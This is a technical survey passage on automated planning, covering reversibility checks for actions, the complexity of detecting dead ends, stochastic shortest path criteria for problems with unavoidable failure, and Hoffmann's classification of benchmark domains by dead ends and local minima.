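### The precondition-variable theorem

A theorem by Chrpa and colleagues covers this case. If an action changes only variables from its own preconditions, it is universally uniformly reversible exactly when some reverse plan involves only variables from those preconditions.

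Only one direction of the theorem depends on its other assumption, that every variable has at least two possible values. If a reverse plan involves a variable outside the preconditions, this assumption guarantees that there is a state in which that variable has the wrong value and the plan fails. A reverse plan that involves only variables from the preconditions works in every state even without the assumption.

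The theorem allows checking the action on a much smaller state space. Projecting the state space onto a set of variables merges all states that differ only in the other variables. For drive(A,B), the projection keeps only the truck's position, which reduces the twelve states to three.

If there is a road from C to A, the three states form a loop. Every action on the path from B back to A is a drive action, which involves only the truck's position, so by the test drive(A,B) is universally uniformly reversible.

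Without the road from C to A, one can get from B to C but no further, so the projection contains no path back to A. Ignoring variables removes requirements from actions, which may create paths that do not exist in the full problem but never removes a real one. Therefore, no sequence of actions undoes drive(A,B) in any state. This is a stronger result than the absence of a uniform reverse plan, and Chrpa and colleagues call such an action universally irreversible.

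Some actions get neither verdict, because a projected path may depend on actions that also involve ignored variables. In the counter, for example, the action that turns the last digit from 0 to 1 has only that digit as a precondition. The digit can return to 0 in the projection, but the actions that do this also involve other digits. Turning the digit to 1 is therefore not universally uniformly reversible. It is not irreversible either, because counting all the way round undoes it in every state, with a sequence that depends on the state.

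For some actions in the gap, a checker can test reversibility over a smaller set of states. In the variant where a truck may drive only to a free place, returning from B to A depends on C being free. Chrpa and colleagues add a dummy action with the same effects as drive(A,B), but with "A is occupied" and "C is free" as extra preconditions. The projection now includes whether C is free, and the test succeeds. They proved that the dummy action is universally uniformly reversible exactly when the original action is uniformly φ-reversible, where φ is the conjunction of the dummy's preconditions. To use this method, someone must first propose a suitable φ.

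How much the projection shrinks the state space depends on the number of variables in the precondition. If ten truck tasks run side by side, the full state space has 12¹⁰ states, or about 62 billion, while the projection for one drive still has three. The action *start* from the hardness proof mentions every variable, so its projection is no smaller than the full state space, and the test can still be as hard as planning in the worst case. Chrpa and colleagues recommend the test as a less computationally demanding alternative to the method of Daum and colleagues, which uses contingent planning, a problem that is EXPSPACE-hard in general. The test answers a narrower question, though, because Daum and colleagues allow the undo plan to depend on the state.

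### Actions with several outcomes

Weak reversibility, which requires only a chance of returning, remains PSPACE-complete in all the variants that Med and colleagues studied. Strong reversibility is EXPTIME-complete because checking it means solving a FOND planning task for each starting state, and FOND planning is EXPTIME-complete. Solving exponentially many such tasks still takes only exponential time.

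The exact complexity of strong uniform reversibility is still open. A single policy has to return the agent to *s*₁ if it started in *s*₁ and to *s*₂ if it started in *s*₂. The policy depends only on the current state, so if the two recoveries pass through the same intermediate state, it selects the same action for both. The recoveries must therefore share no intermediate state, and nobody has found an exponential-time algorithm that ensures this or proved that the problem needs more time.

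### Checking schemas

Reversibility is undecidable for schemas mainly because φ can be any first-order formula. If nothing can undo a schema, and φ includes the requirement that the schema is applicable, then the schema is φ-reversible only if no state satisfies φ. An algorithm that decided reversibility could therefore also decide whether an arbitrary first-order formula is true in some finite structure, which Trakhtenbrot's theorem proves impossible.

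Fixing the set of objects makes the problem decidable, since a program can then write out all the ground actions. With *n* objects, a schema with *k* parameters has up to *n*ᵏ ground actions, which is exponential in the size of the domain if *k* can grow. Running a polynomial-memory check on an exponentially large input takes exponential memory. Morak and colleagues use a version of the construction with *start* and *end* to prove that this is unavoidable in the worst case. Hand-written schemas tend to have few parameters. For example, drive(x,y) has two, so 100 places produce at most 10,000 ground actions.

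Universal uniform reversibility is no harder to decide for schemas than for ground actions. A reverse plan can use only facts from the preconditions, and those facts mention only the schema's own parameters, so no other truck, package or place can appear in the plan. Checking a single ground action is therefore enough.

Few actions in plain STRIPS qualify, as the package-loading example showed. A qualifying action can add only facts that are already among its preconditions, so only its deletions can change the state.

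### Dead ends

A state is a dead end exactly when the task that starts there is unsolvable, so deciding whether a given state is a dead end is PSPACE-complete too. Hoffmann and Nebel proved that deciding whether a whole task is free of dead ends is also PSPACE-complete, even though it concerns every reachable state.

The hardness proof adds an action to the task that applies in every state and restores the initial state. If the original task has a plan, the new one has no dead ends, because one can always return to the initial state and follow the plan. If the original task has no plan, the initial state is a dead end. For the upper bound, an algorithm can guess a state and verify, using polynomial memory, that the state is reachable and that the goal is not reachable from it.

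The added action makes every action in the new task undoable, so the proof also shows that knowing all actions are undoable does not make it easier to decide whether the goal is reachable. Already having a plan does not, in the worst case, make it easier to decide whether a task has dead ends. One can give any task a new initial state with two actions, one leading to a final goal state and the other to the old initial state. The new task has a plan, but it is free of dead ends only if the old one was.

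Easier tests can confirm that a solvable task has no dead ends, but failing one does not prove that dead ends exist. Hoffmann and Nebel discuss a property called symmetry, which roughly means that each step can be undone by a single action. Testing for it is co-NP-complete. A polynomial-time test exists for a special case of symmetry, but hardly any benchmarks of the time passed it. The test for inverse actions also takes polynomial time, and many benchmarks passed it. The Tireworld domain, which is about changing a tyre, has no dead ends but fails the inverse-action test because some of its actions have no inverse. Partly for this reason, Hoffmann and Nebel did not use the test to choose between FF's fast search and its more cautious one.

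### Worst cases and real actions

These proofs imply that if P ≠ PSPACE, as is commonly believed, no reversibility checker can be fast, cover all STRIPS domains and always reach a verdict. A checker that runs out of time on an action has not shown that the action is irreversible, so a careful user would treat the result as unknown.

The proofs don't show how often reversibility is hard to decide. They depend on actions that people rarely write, such as *start*, which mentions every variable in the task. Hoffmann and Nebel observed that in almost all benchmark domains of their time one could find a plan in polynomial time, although planning in general is PSPACE-complete. Reversibility checks may be similarly easy in practice, but establishing that would take measurements.

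A verdict of "reversible" is also easier to confirm than one of "irreversible" when the checker produces a short uniform reverse plan, because a reader can go through the steps and see that the plan works. Confirming that an action is irreversible means ruling out every possible action sequence, and in general no short proof of this is known. That is unfortunate for safety, where irreversible actions matter most. The projection test helps with some of them, since a missing path in a three-state graph is easy to check by hand.

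An action can be reversible even if there is no upper limit on the cost of undoing it. Canonaco and colleagues show this with a shopping agent, in a model where returning an item costs 10 and every other action costs 1. Removing an item from the cart costs 1. Once an ordered item has shipped, getting back to the state with the item in the cart costs at least 12, because the agent has to return it, search for it again and add it to the cart. Adding it may fail because the item has become unavailable, and the agent then has to search and try again. Placing the order is still strongly reversible, because under the fairness assumption one of the attempts eventually succeeds, but the total cost of the attempts has no upper limit.

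## The theory of planning when a dead end cannot be ruled out

The shopping agent's cost of undoing its order has no upper limit, but if the agent knows how likely each outcome is, it can calculate an average. Suppose each attempt to get the item back into the cart costs 2 (one search and one addition) and succeeds half the time. The expected cost *x* of all the attempts then satisfies

*x* = 2 + ½*x*,

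because the agent pays for one attempt and, half the time, is back where it started. The solution is *x* = 4, so with the return fee of 10, undoing the order costs 14 on average.

The average is finite only because the agent is certain to succeed eventually. If there were even a small chance that the shop had stopped selling the item, the agent might search forever, and its expected cost would be infinite. The standard theory of planning with probabilities excludes such cases by assumption. Since about 2011, researchers have proposed several ways to drop that assumption, and these lead the agent to different choices.

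### The stochastic shortest path problem

The standard model is the stochastic shortest path problem (SSP). In the version that Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, start from, there are finitely many states and actions. Action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s*′ with probability *T*(*s*,*a*,*s*′) and costs *c*(*s*,*a*). Once the agent reaches a goal state, it stays there and pays nothing more. The expected cost of a policy π from *s* is

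*J*(π,*s*) = E[*c*(*s*₀,*a*₀) + *c*(*s*₁,*a*₁) + *c*(*s*₂,*a*₂) + …], with *s*₀ = *s*,

where the later states depend on chance and on the actions that π chooses.

Let *V*(*s*) be the lowest expected cost that any policy achieves from *s*. It is 0 in a goal state, and everywhere else it satisfies the Bellman equation:

*V*(*s*) = minₐ [*c*(*s*,*a*) + Σₛ′ *T*(*s*,*a*,*s*′) *V*(*s*′)].

The equation for *x* above is the special case with one state and one action. The basic solution method, value iteration, starts from any estimate of *V* and repeatedly replaces it with the right-hand side. For the shopping agent, starting from 0 gives 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and so on towards 4.

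Value iteration is guaranteed to find an optimal solution under two conditions. Some policy must reach the goal with probability 1 from every state (a proper policy), and every policy that may fail to reach the goal must have infinite expected cost from the states where it may fail. Solvers usually guarantee the second condition by requiring every action to have a positive cost, so that an agent cannot loop forever at zero cost instead of reaching the goal.

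With finitely many states, a policy is proper exactly when the goal remains reachable under it from every state it can lead to. In FOND planning, such a policy is a strong cyclic plan. Whether a proper policy exists therefore depends only on which outcomes are possible, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of an unavoidable dead end rules one out.

### Two routes with infinite cost

Suppose a truck can take either of two routes to its destination. The risky route costs 2 and succeeds with probability 0.9. The careful route costs 10 and succeeds with probability 0.99. If the trip fails, the truck is stranded for good and costs 1 per day from then on. The expected cost of the risky route is

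2 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × ∞ = ∞,

and that of the careful route is 10 + 0.01 × ∞, which is also infinite. So is that of a route that succeeds 999,999 times in a million. The criterion ranks all of them equally, and value iteration never settles, because each round adds 1 to its estimate for the stranded truck.

If a stranded truck costs nothing, the averages are finite again (2 and 10), but a route that costs 1 and always fails now has a lower average cost than either. *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) gives a small example of this kind, in which one action has a negative cost, meaning a reward. One policy reaches the goal with probability 0.95 at an expected cost of 1.1, and another reaches it with probability 0.05 at an expected cost of −0.9. Minimising expected cost selects the second, which nearly always fails.

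### Dead ends that the agent can avoid

The easiest case is when dead ends exist but some policy avoids them all. In the truck task with two one-way roads, for example, a truck that loads the package first never reaches a dead end. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld therefore require a proper policy only from the known initial state *s*₀, and minimise *J*(π,*s*₀).

Value iteration over all states still fails, because the estimates for the dead ends go on rising. Heuristic search with optimistic estimates updates only states that still look worth visiting, so it does not have this problem. Suppose each action costs 1. The search may first consider driving off without the package, but its estimate for that option rises with every update. Once the estimate exceeds 4, the cost of the real plan, the search drops it. (Some algorithms need a small change so that they don't keep updating dead ends forever.)

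### Maximising the probability of success

If no policy is certain to succeed, one can ignore costs and maximise the probability of ever reaching the goal. This criterion is known as MAXPROB. Writing *P*(π,*s*) for the probability that π reaches the goal from *s*, the objective is

*P*ₘₐₓ(*s*) = max over π of *P*(π,*s*).

It equals 1 in a goal state and elsewhere satisfies

*P*ₘₐₓ(*s*) = maxₐ Σₛ′ *T*(*s*,*a*,*s*′) *P*ₘₐₓ(*s*′).

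A dead end is a state where *P*ₘₐₓ(*s*) = 0. For the truck, MAXPROB selects the careful route because it reaches the goal with probability 0.99 rather than 0.9.

*Heuristic Search for Generalized Stochastic Shortest Path MDPs* (Kolobov, Mausam and colleagues, 2011) motivates MAXPROB with the shutdown of a nuclear reactor. The cost of a failed shutdown is hard to estimate, and maximising the probability of success makes the estimate unnecessary. But MAXPROB ignores all other costs too. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) illustrates this with a choice between reaching the goal in one step and reaching it through a chain of *k* intermediate states. Both are certain to succeed, so they are equally good under MAXPROB, however large *k* is.

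MAXPROB also causes a technical problem that SSPs avoid by requiring positive costs. Consider a simplified reactor. With the control rods in, the operator can attempt a shutdown, which succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a permanent failure. The operator can also raise the rods and insert them again, as often as desired. Let *p* be the estimate for "rods in", *q* for "rods out" and *f* for the failed state, which only leads back to itself. The equations are

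*p* = max(*q*, 0.9 + 0.1*f*), *q* = *p*, *f* = *f*.

The correct solution is *p* = *q* = 0.9 and *f* = 0, but *p* = *q* = *f* = 1 and infinitely many other values also satisfy all three equations. The estimates for "rods in" and "rods out" can depend on each other in a loop, without either depending on an actual shutdown. In an SSP, each round of such a loop adds a cost, so false estimates cannot support each other indefinitely.

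Value iteration that starts from 0 does find 0.9, but it has to store a value for every state. Heuristic search saves memory by starting from optimistic estimates, here 1, and those are exactly the ones that get stuck. FRET (Find, Revise, Eliminate Traps), the method in the 2011 paper, alternates ordinary updates with a search for traps, by which it means groups of states without a goal that the agent never leaves if it only takes the actions that currently look best. On the reactor it works as follows:

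1. All estimates are 1, and updating changes nothing. The failed state is a trap that no action at all leaves, so FRET sets *f* to 0.
2. Attempting a shutdown is now worth 0.9, but raising the rods still appears to be worth 1. "Rods in" and "rods out" therefore form a trap, though one with an exit. FRET sets both estimates to the value of the best exit, 0.9.
3. Updating changes nothing and no traps remain, so the estimates are correct.

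Even with correct estimates, raising the rods looks as good as attempting the shutdown, because it leads to a state that is also worth 0.9. An operator could therefore alternate between the two states forever without making an attempt. FRET avoids this by building its policy backwards from the goal, giving a state an action only if that action can lead to a state the policy already covers.

### A price for failure

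Another option is to assign a finite penalty *D* to failure. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld give the example of someone who has to get to a concert in another city the same day and can either hire an expensive jet or take a cheap flight with a risky connection. Missing the concert costs no more than the concert ticket, so the cheap flight may be the better choice.

Charging *D* only in dead ends has an odd consequence. Suppose the only action in a state costs ε(*D* + 1) and reaches the goal with a small probability ε. Its expected cost is

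ε(*D* + 1) + (1 − ε)*D* = *D* + ε,

so the state appears worse than a dead end, although the goal is still reachable from it. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld therefore let the agent give up in any state by paying *D*, which changes the Bellman equation to

*V*(*s*) = min{*D*, minₐ [*c*(*s*,*a*) + Σₛ′ *T*(*s*,*a*,*s*′) *V*(*s*′)]}.

Giving up works like an extra action with cost *D* that always leads to the goal. Every state then has a proper policy, so the problem is an ordinary SSP that existing algorithms can solve.

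For the two routes, the expected totals are 2 + 0.1*D* and 10 + 0.01*D*.

| Penalty *D* | Give up at once | Risky route | Careful route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1** | 2.1 | 10.01 |
| 50 | 50 | **7** | 10.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 | **11** |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 102 | **20** |

If the penalty *D* for a failure is below about 2.2, the trip isn't worth attempting. Above that, the risky route is best until *D* reaches about 89. The careful route costs 8 more per trip and prevents an average of 0.09 failures, so it is better when *D* is greater than 8/0.09.

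A dead-end penalty *D* near the value at which the optimal policy changes does little to ensure a safe choice. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld give an example with *D* = 4 in which one action costs 1 and succeeds half the time, while another costs 3 and always succeeds. Both have an expected total cost of 3, including the penalty, so a solver may return either.

Discounting is a common alternative that also assigns a finite penalty to failure, but implicitly. It multiplies the cost of each later step by a further factor γ below 1, which keeps every total finite. If the stranded truck incurs a cost of 1 per step forever, its discounted total is 1/(1 − γ), a penalty of 100 when γ = 0.99 and 50 when γ = 0.98. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.98 switches the truck from the careful route to the risky one.

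If some dead ends have higher costs than others, there may be no value of γ for which discounting yields the safest policy. Teichteil-Königsbuch designed a grid world to show this, in which doors may close behind or in front of an agent and never open again. The route with the best chance of success passes doors that, once closed, raise the cost of every later step. A discounted criterion leads the agent to the other doors, because being locked in there has a lower cost.

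### Probability first, cost second

Some failures seem too serious to price. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld's example is an ascent of Mount Everest, where they take the cost of a climber's death to be infinite. Since expected costs are then infinite for every policy, they rank policies by two numbers in order:

1. maximise *P*(π,*s*);
2. among the policies that achieve the maximum, minimise E[total cost | π reaches the goal].

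To find such a policy, one first computes *P*ₘₐₓ, discards all actions that do not achieve it, and removes the dead ends. Then one replaces each remaining transition probability with

*T*(*s*,*a*,*s*′) × *P*ₘₐₓ(*s*′) / *P*ₘₐₓ(*s*),

which is the probability of that transition given that the agent eventually reaches the goal. For the careful route, the probability of arriving becomes 0.99 × 1/0.99 = 1 and that of getting stranded becomes 0. What remains is an ordinary SSP, and its solution gives the second number, here 10.

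Teichteil-Königsbuch proposed the same ranking in the same year under the name "stochastic safest and shortest path problems". In his example with the negative cost, the two safest policies both succeed with probability 0.95. The better one reaches the goal at cost 1 with probability 0.9 and at cost 2 with probability 0.05, so its cost given success is (0.9 × 1 + 0.05 × 2)/0.95, or about 1.05. He proved that the success probability and the cost given success are both finite for any fixed policy, even with zero-cost or negative-cost loops. But his method for finding the best policy requires positive costs. A policy that circles forever then has infinite cost, so minimising cost also eliminates the loops that cause trouble for MAXPROB.

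Both versions ignore what the agent spends on attempts that fail. In 2017, Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux proposed to count it, in a criterion called minimum cost given maximum probability (MCMP). The first step is the same, but the second minimises

E[total cost until the agent reaches the goal or can no longer reach it].

*Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes this as letting the agent stop once the goal is out of reach, so that it incurs no further cost. The difference matters when two policies are equally likely to reach the goal. Suppose both succeed with probability 0.9, but one always costs 2, while the other costs 1 if it succeeds and 50 if it fails. The second has the lower expected cost given success, but under MCMP its expected cost is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9, so the first is better.

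Under all these probability-first criteria, the truck takes the careful route, and it would still do so if that route cost a million.

### Should an irreversible loss have a price?

The obvious objection to a finite penalty is that it treats a permanent loss as a cost that savings elsewhere can offset. With *D* = 50, the planner strands one truck in ten to save 8 per trip. If a failed trip kills the driver, this seems like the wrong kind of calculation.

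But leaving failure without an assigned cost also causes problems. Suppose the careful route costs 10,000 and succeeds with probability 0.9001, against 0.9 for the risky one. Under the probability-first criteria, the agent still takes the careful route, at a cost of nearly 100 million per failure prevented. Costs affect the decision only if two policies have exactly the same probability of success, which will rarely happen when the probabilities are estimates. An error in the fourth decimal place can therefore determine which policy the agent follows, however much their costs differ.

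Kolobov, Mausam and Weld proved that every problem has a finite threshold above which any penalty *D* yields the same optimal policies as the probability-first ranking. The threshold is about 89 in the original two-route example and nearly 100 million in the version with the 10,000 route. They know of no principled way to choose a large enough *D* in advance, although a guess of 500 was always large enough in their tests.

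An agent that ranks the probability of reaching the goal first therefore acts as if failure carried a finite penalty, large enough to settle every choice in the problem at hand. I think the theorem suggests that this weakens the objection to finite penalties, but it doesn't determine how large the penalty should be.

Both approaches also handle Everest badly, because they count staying at base camp as the same failure as dying on the way up. Under the probability-first ranking, staying at base camp has a success probability of 0, so an ascent that kills 99 climbers in 100 is preferable. With a finite penalty, giving up and dying both cost *D*, so the same ascent is worthwhile if the climb itself costs less than *D*/100. To represent the difference, the modeller still has to assign a separate cost to dying.

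### Trade-offs and limits on risk

Several criteria lie between the two extremes. One, called GUBS (Goals with Utility-Based Semantics), scores each possible course of events by a utility *u* that falls as the total cost rises, and adds a constant *K* if the agent reaches the goal. The agent maximises

E[*u*(total cost) + *K* × (1 if it reaches the goal, otherwise 0)].

Crispino, Freire and Delgado recommend it for problems with unavoidable dead ends because it combines priority for the goal with expected utility theory. If *u* = e^(−cost/10), an endless failure has utility 0, and the truck takes the careful route when *K* is above about 4.1. With *K* = 10, the truck would take that route at any cost, because *u* cannot fall below 0, which limits the loss. But it would refuse the route that succeeds with probability 0.9001 and costs 10,000, because the small gain in safety is worth only 0.001.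 According to *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* (2019), a drawback is that the best action may depend on the cost already incurred as well as the current state, because that cost affects how much further cost matters.

Meggendorfer objects in *Risk-Aware Stochastic Shortest Path* that an average hides rare bad outcomes, and instead minimises the conditional value-at-risk, the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. If we combine this with a penalty *D* and take the worst tenth, the risky route scores 2 + *D*, because all of those outcomes are failures, and the careful route scores 10 + 0.1*D*. The careful route is now better when the penalty exceeds about 8.9, instead of 89.

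A user may find it easier to state an acceptable probability of failure than a penalty for it. Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, argues that policies with the maximum probability of success can be too conservative. The paper instead minimises either of the two probability-first costs over all policies that fail with probability at most ε. The truck may take the risky route if ε = 0.1 but must take the careful one if ε = 0.01.

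For limits in between, the best policy may choose at random. With ε = 0.05, the truck can take the risky route with probability 4/9 and the careful one otherwise. It then fails with probability 0.05 and, counting the cost of failures, spends about 6.4 on average instead of 10. However, the limit holds only before the random choice is made. If the risky route is chosen, the chance of failure is 10 percent, twice the limit.

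Such policies are hard to compute because the cost is summed over time steps, while the failure probability depends on whether the agent ever reaches the goal. Otsubo replaces the failure probability with a discounted total that adds (1 − γ)γᵗ for each time step *t* the agent spends away from the goal. This total is 1 for an agent that never arrives and 1 − γⁿ for one that arrives at step *n*, so it is positive even when the agent succeeds. It therefore overestimates the failure probability, and any policy that keeps it within the limit also meets the limit on the failure probability. The overestimate shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1.

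*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) studies a related problem in control theory, where a system must stay within a safe set at all times with probability at least 1 − ε while minimising a discounted cost. Here too the best policy may need randomness and may depend on the past as well as the current state. A likely reason is that once the system has left the safe set, that run has already violated the constraint, so the constraint no longer limits what the system does for the rest of the run.

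Two other recent papers keep the original assumption that some policy reaches the goal with probability 1, which excludes even the truck with its two routes. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) ranks several objectives by importance, and *Risk-Aware Motion Planning and Control under Unknown Dynamics with Hybrid Observations* (2026) plans for systems with unknown dynamics. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* allows unavoidable failure but assumes that the agent cannot stay in a loop forever without finishing, so it avoids the problem that FRET was built to solve.

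## Surveys of which benchmark domains contain dead ends

The criteria for weighing dead ends matter only in problems that have them. To find out how common such problems are, researchers have looked at the benchmarks they use to compare planners.

Most benchmark domains come from the International Planning Competition (IPC), which started in 1998. For each competition, the organisers publish a set of domains and a series of tasks for each. All tasks in a domain share the same action schemas, so a single proof about dead ends can cover every task. This avoids checking tasks one at a time, which would be slow because deciding whether a task has dead ends is PSPACE-complete, and the answers would not carry over to larger tasks. For example, in the Logistics domain, trucks and aeroplanes carry packages between cities. Every vehicle can go back the way it came, and unloading undoes loading, so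 a solvable Logistics task of any size has no dead ends.

### Four classes

Hoffmann's 2005 study of 30 domains sorts state spaces into four classes. Two of the classes depend on the heuristic as well as the domain. Hoffmann uses *h*⁺, the length of the shortest plan for the delete relaxation (the simplified task in which actions never make a fact false). If even the simplified task has no plan, *h*⁺ is infinite and the state is certainly a dead end. The state space of a task is

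- undirected if, whenever an action leads from *s* to *s*′, some action leads directly from *s*′ back to *s*, as in Logistics and Ferry;
- harmless if at least one step has no such direct way back, but the goal is reachable from every state the task can reach, as in Zenotravel and Tireworld;
- recognised if there are dead ends and the heuristic gives all of them the value infinity, as in Rovers (planetary rovers that collect samples) and Schedule (objects that pass through a workshop's machines);
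- unrecognised if the heuristic gives at least one dead end a finite value, as in Mystery (deliveries with limited fuel) and Freecell (the card game).

The truck task with two one-way roads is recognised because its three dead ends are unsolvable even under the delete relaxation. In each, the truck has left the package behind and still has no road back.

Now suppose that the roads run both ways but each drive uses a unit of fuel. The truck is at A with one unit left, and it has to fetch a package from B. This is a dead end, because the truck can reach B but cannot return. In the delete relaxation, however, driving to B does not remove the truck from A, so the plan "drive to B, load, unload at A" works and *h*⁺ is 3.

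Hoffmann assigns a domain to the worst class that any of its solvable tasks falls into. Miconic-ADL, a domain about a lift, is harmless as long as passengers can travel freely, but some tasks restrict who may go where. Suppose one passenger in the lift may only travel down, and another may not enter that passenger's destination floor and has to get out further down. Neither can leave first, so the state is a dead end. The delete relaxation does not detect it because, in the relaxation, the lift can be at both floors at once.

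### Proving that a domain has no dead ends

Hoffmann gives a condition on actions for each of the two classes without dead ends. If every action is invertible, in the one-step sense defined earlier, the state space is undirected. The condition for harmless tasks is more interesting because it allows some irreversible actions. A solvable task has no dead ends if each of its actions either

1. is at-least-invertible, meaning that a single further action restores everything that was true before; or
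2. adds only facts that no action ever deletes, and deletes only facts that neither the goal nor any other action requires.

Inflating a flat wheel in Tireworld is an action of the latter sort. No action can restore the deleted fact "wheel is not inflated", so inflating the wheel is neither reversible nor rectifiable, but nothing else in the domain requires a flat wheel.

Such actions cannot create a dead end, for much the same reason as actions that can be undone. From any reachable state, one can undo the earlier actions in reverse order, skipping those that have no inverse. The resulting state contains everything useful from the initial state, plus the permanent effects of the skipped actions. Any plan for the original task works from there, and it can omit actions whose effects are already in place. The conditions apply to ground actions, but Hoffmann obtained results for whole domains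 by checking them for arbitrary objects.

The argument depends on the goal, unlike a proof that an action is reversible. If someone added a goal or an action that required a flat wheel, inflating the wheel would no longer meet the condition. The harmless class also includes both reversible and irreversible actions. Every flight in Zenotravel can be undone, although this takes several actions, while inflating a wheel in Tireworld is permanent but doesn't stop the planner from reaching the goal.

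### Results for the 30 domains

Twenty of the 30 domains have no dead ends in any solvable task. *h*⁺ recognises all dead ends in four of the other ten and misses some in the remaining six. The table also shows how these classes relate to local minima, explained below.

| Class | Domains | Local minima with no bound on the way out |
|---|---|---|
| Undirected (10) | Blocksworld with and without a robot arm, Briefcaseworld, Depots, Driverlog, Ferry, Fridge, Gripper, Hanoi, Logistics | Blocksworld with an arm, Depots, Driverlog |
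| Harmless (10) | Grid, Miconic-SIMPLE, Miconic-STRIPS, Movie, Pipesworld, PSR, Satellite, Simple-Tsp, Tireworld, Zenotravel | Pipesworld, PSR |
| Recognised (4) | Dining-Philosophers, Optical-Telegraph, Rovers, Schedule | Optical-Telegraph, Rovers |
| Unrecognised (6) | Airport, Assembly, Freecell, Miconic-ADL, Mprime, Mystery | all six |

Two of the domains in this count, Dining-Philosophers and Optical-Telegraph, are automatic translations of models written for another tool. Their dead ends arise when, for example, a process starts to read from an empty queue and can never finish. Hoffmann attributes this to what seem to be bugs in the encoding, and correcting them in the obvious way makes both domains harmless. That leaves eight of the 30 domains with dead ends that are presumably intended.

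A local minimum is a region of states that a search can leave only by first passing through states with worse heuristic values. Suppose a robot arm holds block C while block B stands on block A, and the goal is to have B on the table and C on B. In the delete relaxation, stacking C on B leaves B clear, so the arm can do that first and then move B to the table, which makes *h*⁺ 3. The only shortest real plan starts by putting C on the table, which raises *h*⁺ to 4. Blocksworld therefore has local minima under *h*⁺, but it has no dead ends because every action has an inverse.

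With taller stacks, the search has to go further before the estimate improves, so no fixed number of steps is enough for all tasks. Such a bound does exist in 17 domains, 13 of which have no local minima. Every region of unrecognised dead ends contains a local minimum with no way out, but a local minimum does not imply a dead end. Among the states reachable from an unrecognised dead end, one has the lowest estimate, and since it cannot be a goal state, the search can never reach a lower estimate.

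FF's fast search looks for a better state by trying all sequences of one action, then of two, and so on. If the number of steps needed to reach a better state is bounded both in local minima and on plateaus (flat regions where all neighbouring states look equally good), each search stays small, and the whole search takes polynomial time, given exact *h*⁺ values. Twelve domains meet both conditions, and FF excels in all of them except Dining-Philosophers, where the proved bound is 31 steps.

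Outside these twelve domains, a domain's class alone is a poor predictor of FF's success. Blocksworld with an arm, Depots and Driverlog have no dead ends, yet they are among the domains where FF performs worst. Assembly has unrecognised dead ends, but FF solved the largest competition task in under half a second, with a plan of 112 steps. Dead ends in Assembly require constraints that force the parts together in a circular order, and only one task from the first competition could have produced such an order. A domain's class describes its worst case, and published tasks may never come close to it.

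### Hand proofs and samples

Hoffmann proved every entry in the table by hand. A 138-page technical report contains the full proofs for 25 of the domains, but the five domains new in the 2004 competition have only proof sketches. Each new domain requires a new proof, which Hoffmann calls the biggest drawback of the work.

FF approximates *h*⁺, which is NP-hard to compute, by the length of a relaxed plan that may be longer than necessary. Hoffmann proved that both values are infinite in exactly the same states, so the approximation makes no difference for dead ends. For local minima, the evidence is only experimental. In random tasks from 20 domains, Hoffmann sampled 100 states per task by applying random actions, and checked whether each state had a path to the goal along which FF's estimate never rose. In 11 of the 13 domains without local minima under *h*⁺, nearly all sampled states did.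 The exceptions were Grid, where up to 62 percent of the sampled states failed the check, and Hanoi, where all of them failed in the larger tasks.

### TorchLight

Hoffmann (2014), in *Analyzing Search Topology Without Running Any Search*, presents TorchLight, a program that tries to produce some of these proofs automatically. It analyses the causal graph, in which each point is a variable and an arrow leads from *x* to *y* if some action needs a particular value of *x* to change *y*. The graph for Logistics has no cycles, because a package's position depends on the positions of vehicles, which depend on nothing else. Blocksworld with an arm has a cyclic graph, since picking up a block requires the arm to be empty, and whether the arm is empty depends on putting down blocks.

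The basic theorem is that if the causal graph has no cycles and every change of a variable can be reversed under the same conditions, there are no local minima under *h*⁺. Suppose a truck has to drive three steps to fetch a package. After one step, the relaxed plan can replace the drive already made with a drive back, so its length, and therefore the estimate, does not increase. Once the truck has loaded the package, the relaxed plan no longer needs the loading action, so the estimate falls. The same argument works for longer chains, such as when a driver has to catch a bus to reach the truck. TorchLight uses a more general version that allows certain side effects and permanent changes such as inflating a wheel.

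It deals with local minima and not directly with dead ends, because simple tests for the undirected and harmless classes already existed. A positive result for a whole task still rules out unrecognised dead ends, since it guarantees that any state with a finite, nonzero *h*⁺ has a path to a state with a lower *h*⁺, and repeating this eventually leads to the goal.

TorchLight found such a proof in only 4 of the 37 domains that Hoffmann tried: Logistics, Miconic-STRIPS, Movie and Simple-Tsp. The 37 include the STRIPS domains from the 2005 study and domains from the 2006 and 2008 competitions. In Satellite, 97 percent of the parts of the proof succeeded, but the proof is valid only if every part does. In Gripper, a robot carries balls with two hands and needs a free hand to pick one up. Dropping a ball frees a hand, so TorchLight finds a cycle in which a ball seems to depend on itself, although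 no sensible plan drops a ball in order to pick up the same one.

A weaker analysis avoids this problem by examining individual states using FF's relaxed plans, but it loses the guarantee. It reported no local minimum at any sampled state in Gripper, Ferry, Elevators and Transport. Hoffmann acknowledges that a brief search around each sampled state was about as informative in these benchmarks, so TorchLight is useful mainly for its proofs and diagnoses.

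Each diagnosis names an action and a fact that the action deletes. For Satellite, the program reports that switching on an instrument deletes its calibration, which is also why switching an instrument off is hard to undo. In 30 of 35 tasks from Mprime (a version of Mystery in which places can pass fuel to each other), the top-ranked diagnosis was fuel consumption. For Tireworld, the program often identifies the jack, which is unavailable while it holds up a wheel, even though the domain has no local minima. A diagnosis therefore identifies a possible problem but does not prove that one exists.

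### Newer competition domains

Hoffmann also sampled up to 1,000 states per task by random walks and counted those with no relaxed plan. All of these are dead ends, but a dead end can still have a relaxed plan, so the count is a lower bound on the number of dead ends in the sample.

| Domain | Class in the 2005 study | Sampled states with infinite estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Optical-Telegraph | recognised | 98% |
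| Airport | unrecognised | 97% |
| Mystery | unrecognised | 47% |
| Pipesworld, limited tanks | harmless | 9% |
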